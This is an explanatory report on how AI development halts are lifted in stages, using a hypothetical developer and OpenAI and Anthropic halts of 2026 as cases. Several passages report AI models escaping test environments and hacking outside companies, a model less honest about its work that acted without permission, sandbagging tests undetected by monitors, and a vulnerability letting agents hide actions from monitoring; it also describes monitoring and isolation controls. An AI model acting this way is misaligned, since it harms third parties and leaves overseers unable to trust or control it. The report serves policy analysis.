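# Lifting an AI halt in stages: whether to reopen release or training first

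## What a halt stops and the steps by which it is lifted

An AI halt stops the training of stronger AI models, the release of new models to people outside the developer, or both. A developer might halt its own work after an accident or a bad test result, or a government might order a whole industry to stop. When both training and release have stopped, whoever lifts the halt has to choose which to reopen first. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their work in 2026, so there is some practical experience with this choice, though no published paper seems to compare the two sequences directly.

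A halt can stop some steps of AI development while others continue, so the first thing to know about any halt is which steps it covers. When OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. That September, OpenAI committed to slowing or stopping either the development or the deployment of systems it could not make safe enough, which implies that a company can stop one without the other.

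### From pretraining to public product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages that overlap in practice. The most expensive early stage is pretraining, in which the developer feeds a model an enormous amount of text, images and other data that it learns to predict. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which makes pretraining especially sensitive to rules about access to computing power. A government that wanted to stop pretraining could therefore restrict access to the chips.

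Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In many of these tasks the model runs code or uses other tools, so a training run can do damage outside the company before the model is released. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide which could resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

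RL also matters to the design of a halt because a ban on large pretraining runs alone would still allow other ways of improving models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent capability gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computing power during use, and less from making models bigger.

Developers mostly alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification, rather than leaving testing until the end. A halt may have to include tests, because tests of capable models can themselves go wrong (the Hugging Face attack began in one). OpenAI's halt of September 2026 covered both training and evaluation, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. But halting tests also cuts off much of the evidence a developer would use to justify starting again. In August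 OpenAI had partly avoided this problem by continuing some smaller training and evaluations, in part to collect evidence about how its models behaved. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold, as did many other jobs that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

The next step is internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish it from development because the system already performs real tasks. Some models are later released to the public and others never leave the company, as the legal analysis *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out. A halt can also apply to internal use alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited use of a model trained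 for long tasks, saw failures that its tests had missed, and suspended access.

Limited release gives selected outsiders the model before everyone else. OpenAI offered its September 2026 flagship model first to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. The head start was meant to let businesses deal with weaknesses in their own systems, Semafor reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A developer can also restrict access to certain functions rather than to the whole model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a plan to reserve the model's most advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers at first, while ordinary customers got the rest of the model.

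General release is the last step, but developers keep correcting and fine-tuning a model after it, which costs far less than repeating pretraining. Anyone who writes a freeze on new models therefore has to decide whether an updated old model counts as new.

A developer can put a gate between any two of these steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups them into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A model that passes one gate must still pass the others. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for arguing that a training run is acceptably safe, which covered only RL training, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

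### Four states and two routes

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has stopped both training and release. Its one withheld model, Alder, finished training just before the halt, and nobody outside the company has used it. Larkfield also plans a much larger training run, Birch, which should produce a stronger model. Training and release can each be either stopped or allowed, so Larkfield can be in any of four states.

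| State | Training stronger models | Releasing new models | At Larkfield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full halt | Stopped | Stopped | Alder stays inside; Birch waits |
| Only release open | Stopped | Open | The public gets Alder; Birch waits |
| Only training open | Open | Stopped | Birch runs; Alder stays inside, and so does whatever Birch produces |
| Both open | Open | Open | The public gets Alder; Birch runs |

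Both orders start from the full halt and end with training and release open. In the release-first order, the developer begins by releasing finished models while the limits on training stay in force. In the training-first order, training resumes while the deployment freeze, the stop on giving outsiders new models, stays in force. The disagreement is only about which of these middle states to pass through, how long to stay there, and what would justify leaving it.

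The middle states differ in how long they can last. With only release open, Larkfield soon runs out of models to release, because nothing new can follow Alder until Birch starts. With only training open, Larkfield can keep starting new runs after Birch finishes, and its stock of withheld models grows.

The table simplifies the options. Release and training can each be partly reopened, for example by giving Alder to a few security teams or by permitting training runs below a certain size. Larkfield could also reopen both on the same day, or halt one again after reopening it. Or it could set no order in advance and decide whether the evidence supports each step separately, in which case it might end up following either route.

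The table has no column for internal use. Larkfield's staff could use Alder all day in any of the four states, including the full halt, unless the halt also forbids internal use.

### What counts as training

Larkfield might want to do three different kinds of work that are all called training. The first is scaling, which aims to produce a stronger model, as with Birch. The second is retraining a finished model. If Alder tended to go beyond what the user has authorised, for example, Larkfield might want to run another round of RL to fix it. The third is running small experiments, such as short runs on a small model to test whether a new monitoring system catches bad behaviour.

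A halt on "training" that doesn't specify which of these it covers causes a problem for the release-first order. If Larkfield may not retrain Alder, it must either release the model with the fault or withhold it. In the table, "training" therefore means scaling. A limit that also blocks repairs or small experiments is stricter, and anyone who proposes one should make that clear.

In practice, repair and scaling are hard to tell apart. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, also reported that OpenAI hoped to give the same base model more RL and build future generations of GPT-6 from it. That looks like repairing a faulty model and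 building the next one at the same time.

One way to sort training runs is by their expected effect. OpenAI prepares a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a step is acceptably safe) before certain RL runs that it expects to increase a model's capabilities significantly, according to remarks by its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. This seems better than sorting runs by the developer's stated purpose, since a run that Larkfield describes as a repair could still make Alder much more capable. However, it relies on the developer's own forecast.

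A large training run can restart before some smaller ones. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's largest planned RL run was on hold while smaller training continued. By 1 September, according to OpenAI, the company had restarted the large run but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. It did not explain the difference, but it had said in August that many jobs would stay paused until it had moved them into more secure computing environments, starting with safety research. If that is the explanation, the readiness of the computing environment mattered more than the size of the run.

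### Hosted access and published weights

"Release" also covers both hosted access and publishing the model's weights, which a halt ought to treat differently. Under hosted access, the model stays on computers the developer controls, and people use it through an app or a connection from their own software. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards, or switch the model off. Publishing the weights lets anyone download the model and run it themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that its safeguards are then easier to remove, the developer no longer sees what people do with it, and nobody can recall it.

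When OpenAI postponed a downloadable model in July 2025, Altman said one reason for caution was that weights cannot be pulled back once they are out, as Liberal.gr reported in *Techcrunch*. This matters especially for a halt lifted in stages, because part of the appeal of stages is that a developer who finds a problem can go back one. If Larkfield offers Alder as a hosted service and discovers a dangerous flaw in the second week, it can return to the full halt that afternoon. It cannot return Alder to a full halt once it has published the weights. Release here therefore means hosted access unless published weights are specified.

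Hosted access is not perfectly reversible either. Outsiders can train their own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Outsiders keep what they copied even after the developer withdraws the original. Distillation can't by itself push past the leading models, because it needs a stronger model to copy from, but it does spread their abilities through training the developer doesn't control. If Larkfield's halt is voluntary, releasing Alder while Birch waits could help rivals who face no limit on training.

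### What decides between the orders

The two routes differ on three questions, the first of which is what Larkfield would learn. Releasing Alder would show how a finished model behaves among real users, while training Birch would show how a stronger model behaves during training under whatever new safeguards the halt produced. Tests before release do not reliably predict what happens in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so Larkfield has reason to want more evidence about Alder than its laboratory can provide. It is unclear how much the evidence from either model would tell Larkfield about the other.

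The second question is what pressure builds up while one limit stays in force. If Birch is delayed, Larkfield may go on buying chips and gathering data and research ideas, so that the run it eventually starts makes a bigger jump than the postponed one would have. Capability that a developer could reach quickly once a limit is lifted is usually called "overhang". If Alder is held back, Larkfield has paid for a product that earns nothing, and its customers and investors know it.

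In the meantime, Larkfield could leave Alder switched off, use it only to look for holes in the company's own security, or have it write the code for Birch. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators have no independent and reliable way to find out which systems a company runs internally or how it uses them. An official checking that Larkfield had respected its deployment freeze would see the same thing in all three cases: no new model on sale.

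## How OpenAI and Anthropic reopened after their halts of 2026

Five times in 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) stopped part of its work on its strongest models. Neither company seems to have adopted a rule about whether to reopen release or training first. The order can only be worked out from the dates, and for many of those the company is the only source.

### Anthropic and Claude Mythos, February to June

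Anthropic's longest halt affected only release. The company first had its Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access. These dates come from a post on X by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*.

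Nothing in Amodei's account of the delay suggests that training also stopped. So Anthropic was apparently in the middle state of the training-first order for about four months, although it had not reached that state from a full halt.

The models went on sale publicly in June, but the February date relies on Amodei's account. Anthropic also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. Amodei had a reason to stress the commercial cost of the Mythos delay, because he was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to a backlash over its leaked AI safety bill. Amodei listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at Anthropic's commercial expense.

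### OpenAI in August

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This level is defined in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on safeguards for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

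OpenAI also put off Astra's release. The company "voluntarily informed the administration" of this plan, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so the government had not ordered the delay. OpenAI was following its own Preparedness Framework, which committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, as Forlini reported. It acted before confirming that Astra had reached that level, and announced that the model was Critical only on 1 September, by which time it thought the safeguards were good enough for release.

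On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider stop. It had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Forlini called this the first time the company had paused any of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI gave no dates for the two-week pause but wrote as if it were over, so the public probably heard of it only afterward.

OpenAI resumed work in stages. Soon after the Hugging Face attack in July, it restored a limited way for research jobs to run code. After the two-week pause, it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted the largest run, which was meant for future versions of Astra, and on 3 September it began releasing Astra itself as GPT-6 Astra.

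Training therefore reopened before release, but the large run was only six days ahead. Six days is too short for OpenAI to have learned much from the run before customers got Astra. It is as if Larkfield had restarted Birch and put Alder on sale in the same week.

The two steps had different conditions, and those for RL mostly concerned the computing environment. OpenAI required stronger isolation for jobs that run model-written code, and network controls designed so that breaking into one job would not be enough to reach the internet. It also widened its monitoring, which before the summer had concentrated on frontier RL runs and its own staff's use of frontier models, and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools.

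In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

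The largest run also had to wait for more evidence that the models were aligned, meaning that they behaved as intended and accepted human oversight. The smaller runs were meant to supply that evidence. When OpenAI announced the restart, it said only that the new safety and security requirements were in place. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the smaller runs showed, or whether a bad result would have kept the largest one on hold.

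OpenAI was worried that Astra might act without authorisation, or that malicious users might use it to attack other people's systems. Protection against malicious users matters mainly once outsiders have access, so releasing Astra required further safeguards, which may partly explain why release came later. OpenAI cited tests in which Astra refused harmful cyber requests and kept to its permissions more reliably than its predecessor.

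Even then, OpenAI reopened release only in part, limiting advanced cybersecurity work to testers as planned. Defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned everyone else that the safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, even work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

OpenAI made both decisions itself. It had promised on 7 August to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations on testing Astra, and by September both internal and external testers had tried to break the protections against misuse. But when it announced that the large run had restarted, it named no outsider who had reviewed that decision.

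### OpenAI in September

Less than three weeks after the release, OpenAI stopped again. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Some reports date this to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, gives 20 September. The later date fits better, because the stop reportedly lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

This halt was broader than the one in August because it covered all running of OpenAI's most capable models with tools, not only training and evaluation. The escape that led to it also cast doubt on the conditions for the August restart. OpenAI had improved the isolation of its research environments before restarting its largest run, but about three weeks after the restart a model got out through a configuration error. Either the new controls had a gap or OpenAI had not yet applied them everywhere.

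OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, with internet access barred. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These tests are better evidence than the list of controls OpenAI published in August, because an attempted break-out can show that a control doesn't work.

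Outsiders could confirm one of the results. The exercise turned up a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses, and Brotli's developers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. So the agents could find real weaknesses, but they may have missed others, and OpenAI both ran the test and judged the result.

The nearest thing to an outside check was a separate pilot review by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, so their review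 can't count as an independent approval of the restart.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The delay was twice as long as the halt itself. During that time, a rival or government basing its own decisions on the halt would have wrongly believed it was still in force.

During this halt, The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Training resumed three days later. Judging by the dates alone, this is another case of training reopening before release, and a clearer one than August because OpenAI had called off its next release altogether.

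But OpenAI stopped training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for different reasons. It stopped training because a model had got out of its environment, a problem it believed it could fix within days. It withheld Astra because of how the model behaved, and better isolation would not make the model more honest. More RL might, as OpenAI reportedly hoped, but that work could not begin until training reopened. OpenAI therefore had to reopen training before it could release a corrected version of this model.

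### Anthropic in the summer and in November

Anthropic also paused some training over the summer but did not freeze releases. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had paused its higher-risk RL environments (the settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks and had halted external cyber evaluations. Of the five cases, this comes closest to having release open and training closed, but not very close, because the pause covered only some RL environments.

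In November Anthropic restricted both release and training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei wrote that he still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that he wanted the field to slow down enough to proceed safely. He then described what Anthropic had held back.

Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful use, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while testing continued and the company strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026) quotes both passages in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January,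 a delay of at least six weeks, according to the extract StanislavKrym (2026) posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

In the essay, the six weeks apply to pretraining, while the pause on release depends on better classifiers and has no set end date. Press coverage confused the two. Johnson presented the six weeks as extra time to strengthen the safeguards of a model awaiting release. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) is about release, but her article describes a delay to training.

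Anthropic could therefore still reopen either release or training first. If the classifiers are ready before January, it will release new models before pretraining starts. If they take longer, it may start pretraining before it releases its finished models. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that, as of 3 December, pretraining was still due to start in January and the models already on sale were unaffected.

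Amodei wrote only that the pause on release was recent, so it is hard to tell when it began. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post. Either the pause started after that or it applies only to models beyond those two.

Anthropic had decided to delay pretraining before the essay appeared. Tech Trenches found the decision among the risk factors in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights against theft.

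Amodei maintained that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic has been using the time to move its most sensitive training into highly restricted computing clusters and revise its RL environments and pretraining data. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is moving over 100 more employees to safety projects, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These figures measure effort, and many flaws could remain despite the repairs.

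The test for restarting is looser. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means.

Outsiders also can't easily confirm that a delay took place. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training them, as it would have done anyway.

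The prospectus is some evidence against this, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Because of that risk, Tech Trenches accepted that Anthropic had probably moved something, though it was scornful of the announcement. Another commenter thought that an employee would expose a fake pause.

Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture are embedded at Anthropic with what the company calls "employee-like access", Johnson reported. They could in principle confirm when a training run was due and when it started. However, thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the labs have not given evaluators all the access that the phrase implies, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

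People also disagree about how much the pretraining delay slows progress. Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that smaller-scale research and development continued inside Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its own model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) gave this figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but thought it was slightly too low.

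Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but he was comparing it with the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. A delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead and still hardly change when dangerous systems arrive. The forecast depends on a model with a lot of guesswork, but stopping one large training run does seem to do little to slow a company whose research continues.

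### The five cases together

Both times OpenAI came back from a halt, it resumed training before releasing a new model. Neither company has yet ended a halt on both training and release by releasing models first. This only weakly supports reopening training first, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have compared the two orders. It restarted each activity when it judged that the problem with that activity was solved, and the training problems happened to take less time to solve.

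The halts were also short. OpenAI stopped RL generally twice, once for two weeks and once for 11 days, and Anthropic announced a six-week delay to pretraining. A company can rebuild a test environment in that time, but it can't learn how it would be affected by a year of only training or only releasing models. The Mythos delay was longer, but it held back one class of models while the rest of the business carried on.

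OpenAI and Anthropic made all five halts voluntarily. They chose what to stop, set the conditions for reopening and judged whether they had met them. A government that ordered a halt would need another way to judge whether the conditions had been met, and none of these cases tested one. The companies are also the main source for what happened, so the table would omit any halt that a company never mentioned.

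| Halt | What stopped | For how long | What reopened first | What the company cited | Who checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Mythos-class models | About four months | Access for cyber-defence partners, then general release | Stronger cyber safeguards | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, August | RL on models meant for release; the largest RL run; Astra's release | RL two weeks; largest run until 28 August; release until 3 September | Smaller training runs, then the largest run, then Astra with its advanced cyber functions restricted | Isolation and monitoring for training; also misuse protections and tests of Astra for release | OpenAI, with external testers for the misuse protections |
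| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments; external cyber evaluations | Several weeks | Release had stayed open | — | — |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models; GPT-6.1 Astra's release | Training 11 days; October release dropped | RL training and internal use, without internet access | Break-out attempts by its own agents, and fixes for the flaws found | OpenAI; METR and Redwood, in a separate review, had not verified its fixes |
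| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models; full internal use of one model; pretraining of the next | Pretraining at least six weeks; no date for release | Pretraining and release both still on hold in the latest reports, from 30 November to 3 December | Better classifiers needed for release; better weight security and alignment for pretraining | Anthropic; embedded evaluators have some access |

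## The case for releasing finished models before training resumes

Both times OpenAI came back from a halt, it restarted training before it released a new model. The best-known calls for an AI pause suggest the opposite order, because their main demand is that developers stop training stronger models, with no restriction on models already on sale. Nobody seems to have turned this into a plan for lifting a halt, so anyone defending the release-first order has to build the case from arguments made for other purposes.

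The case for releasing Alder first is that Larkfield can learn more about its risks than about Birch's. Alder is finished and its weights no longer change, so Larkfield can test it as often as it likes and let outsiders test it too. Birch is still a plan, and nobody can predict its abilities with much confidence. If Larkfield must take one of the two risks first, it seems sensible to start with the one it can measure. Releasing Alder also gives the public a working model straight away, whereas the public gets nothing from Birch until Larkfield trains and releases it.

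Alder's capability is not entirely fixed. Customers can connect it to new tools or let it work for longer, so it may do things for them that it never did in the laboratory. Tests can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reported that when testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall. Larkfield would still know much more about Alder than about Birch, but it could not treat good test results as proof of what Alder can't do.

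### Calls to stop training alone

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The open letter has more than 31,000 signatures. OpenAI could have complied and kept selling GPT-4, so it would have stopped training without ever halting release. The letter therefore supports the middle stage of a release-first order, in which release is allowed but training is not, and only implies a view about resumption. It also had little immediate effect on OpenAI, which first paused development over safety more than three years later.

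The campaign group PauseAI has said more about when training should restart. PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on the same kind of training "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". In *Pausing AI development might go wrong*, the group rejected the letter's six-month minimum and said the pause should last until there is broad agreement that developers can build such systems safely. It would approve some training runs during the pause so that researchers could learn from larger systems whose safety they could assure. However, PauseAI applies its condition to deployment as well as training, at least for models that use more advanced hardware, so it would not necessarily let Larkfield release Alder before training resumes.

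*We're Not Ready*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests ending a pause in small steps. Developers would resume training once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then stop again before the risk grew. The post suggests this could take decades. It also argues that people can already learn a great deal from existing models, which would make a long training limit easier to accept. Larkfield could release a model during each stop, but that would extend the proposal, which concerns when to scale up.

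In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project raised a different worry, that developers would keep their strongest models to themselves. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he meant a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that the public typically hears about a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expected a company with AGI to keep quiet for longer, while using the system to build stronger ones. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

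Kokotajlo proposed that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they still use internally. He did not want companies to publish the weights, so this would be a large but limited release. He was not writing about a halt, and his proposal ties outside access to internal use whether or not training has stopped. Larkfield would have to give the researchers access to Alder while its own staff were using it, but not if it switched Alder off. His argument therefore counts against a deployment freeze that lets staff keep using the withheld model, and only indirectly supports releasing models before training resumes.

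His group's later proposals also concentrate on development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AIs above a given level of capability. Lifland, writing for the same group, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations with China. He also thinks the government should be able to block releases, because he does not trust companies to weigh the public's interests accurately. His position resembles the release-first order in that it would stop development first, but it does not guarantee that finished models could be released.

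### What people lose while a model stays inside

The simplest argument for release is that people could already be using the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can bring such cures forward, some people will die because release was delayed.

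But Amodei was writing about the technology as a whole. Many of the benefits he hopes for probably need stronger models than today's, so they are at least as much a reason to train Birch as to release Alder. The benefit of releasing Alder first is only what it would add to the models people already have, which may be very little in a freeze of a few weeks. Scripps News noted that Anthropic had updated its top Mythos and Fable models in recent months, so its customers had recent models to use during the November freeze. The loss from withholding a model grows if the halt lasts for years and the model is much better than anything on sale.

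Some benefits also depend on whether a developer can afford to serve the model. Anthropic held back Mythos partly for safety, but according to *AI #162*, the company also described the model as very expensive to run and wanted to make it more efficient before any general release. A training limit might help, since Larkfield could use some of the chips reserved for Birch to serve Alder.

The computer security argument is stronger, because the benefit depends on getting the model early. A company can use a model as good at hacking as Astra to find flaws in its own software. It then has to write a patch and get users to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody hasn't patched. If defenders and attackers get the model on the same day, the attackers may finish first, so defenders need it earlier.

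Any head start for defenders is likely to be short. Amodei estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Chinese models usually trail American ones by six to twelve months at most, and the leading American companies are even closer to each other. If Larkfield kept Alder to itself for six months, it could use up most of the time in which defenders had the better tools. Limiting training by every American developer would not extend that time if Chinese developers kept training.

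Theft could shorten it further. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says that security experts at major labs have told him the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated the labs already and could take what it wanted. His account is second-hand and the experts are unnamed. If they are right, a government with the means could steal Alder while a deployment freeze kept hospitals and banks from using it.

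A developer can do some of this defensive work without releasing anything. For example, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli during an internal test in September, and anyone who installs the repaired version benefits. But Larkfield would mostly find flaws in software that it uses or can inspect. It couldn't check a bank's private code unless the bank handed it over, and most banks would presumably rather run Alder themselves. So the security argument is a good reason to give Alder to defenders, but a weaker reason to give it to everybody.

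Release would also help the public find out what AI can do. Voters and legislators can't respond to a capability they have never heard of, and a company that fears regulation has a reason to keep quiet. Kokotajlo's proposals would meet part of this need without a general release, by having companies publish a safety case and the benchmark scores of their best internal models. Those documents would still come from the companies, but outside access would let people check them. Kokotajlo thought his measures together could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into examining the models and the arguments for their safety.

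### Who has the strongest models

A deployment freeze also leaves the strongest models with the companies that built them. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei says that after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". He points to their data centres, expertise and possible influence over tens or hundreds of millions of users. Kokotajlo fears that the few people in charge of a secret AGI could use it to take over the government, or just to avoid being held responsible for earlier reckless decisions.

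The release-first order has an advantage here. Once Larkfield releases Alder, its customers have the same model as its staff, and Larkfield can't build a stronger one to keep for itself while the training limit holds. If training resumed first, Birch would put the staff further ahead, and every later run would widen the gap.

However, hosted release only partly closes that gap. Larkfield would still hold the weights, decide which customers to cut off, and probably keep a version with fewer restrictions. Even after releasing Astra, OpenAI reserved the model's advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group. Selling Alder to millions of people would also increase Larkfield's daily contact with its users, which Amodei lists as a source of power. Publishing the weights would reduce Larkfield's control much more, but nobody could then undo the release.

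Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would make companies race harder. He changed his mind when he concluded that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. This reasoning is weaker during a halt that binds the whole industry. If rivals have stopped training, a demonstration of Alder could show them what to aim for once the limit lifts.

### What the order requires

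Larkfield must be able to withdraw Alder after release, so it can offer hosted access but can't publish the weights. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei says the release of top-tier models should be "blocked or reversed" if they don't meet high safety standards. A regulator could reverse a hosted release by ordering the developer to close access.

Withdrawal only stops further use. If a criminal has already used Alder to break into a hospital's network, closing the service will not recover the stolen records. Larkfield also has to watch how people use the model so that it notices the problem, and then be willing to act. Acting gets harder as customers build their own products on Alder, because shutting it off would break those products. It would help to decide before the release what would trigger a withdrawal and who could order one.

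Larkfield also needs working protection against misuse before it releases Alder. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and retested it against jailbreaks that had worked earlier. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk. It monitored Astra for misaligned behaviour in every external session where the model used tools, and said this took significant computing power. Larkfield would have to budget for such checks for as long as it offered Alder.

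The training limit must then stay in force after the release. Otherwise, Alder's release is just the first step in ending the halt. OpenAI's release of Astra does not meet this condition, because the company had already restarted its largest run. Sales of Alder would also help pay for Birch, so Larkfield would have more reason to want the limit lifted once Alder had customers.

PauseAI's proposal shows one way to write a limit that is hard to evade. It covers large, general models that have more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or are expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. PauseAI added the capability test because better methods can make smaller models dangerous, but it concedes that capabilities are hard to predict before training. The GPT-4 threshold is also far out of date, so a government using this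 approach now would need a new one. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Such a cap could let Larkfield use its other chips to serve Alder to customers.

### Misuse and limited release

The main objection is that release puts a dangerous tool within reach of people who want to do harm. Anthropic gave this reason for its freeze in November. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* described the freeze as lasting until the company got better at detecting and preventing misuse.

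This is a serious problem for the claim that releasing a finished model is the safer choice. Testing can show Larkfield that Alder is good at breaking into computers, but it can't make Alder safe to sell. Amodei argues that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. The number of users matters too. If Alder's filters stop 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests, that may be good enough for a few hundred employees, but a criminal with many accounts can keep trying.

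Supporters of release can answer that customers did not cause the best-known accidents of 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several that happened during developers' own tests. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords or finding them in a public repository. Meta's Muse reached the internet through a configuration error during a security test and hacked another company. After reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A freeze on release would have prevented none of these accidents. But the models went beyond their instructions in these cases, which are therefore weak evidence of how often people would misuse a released model.

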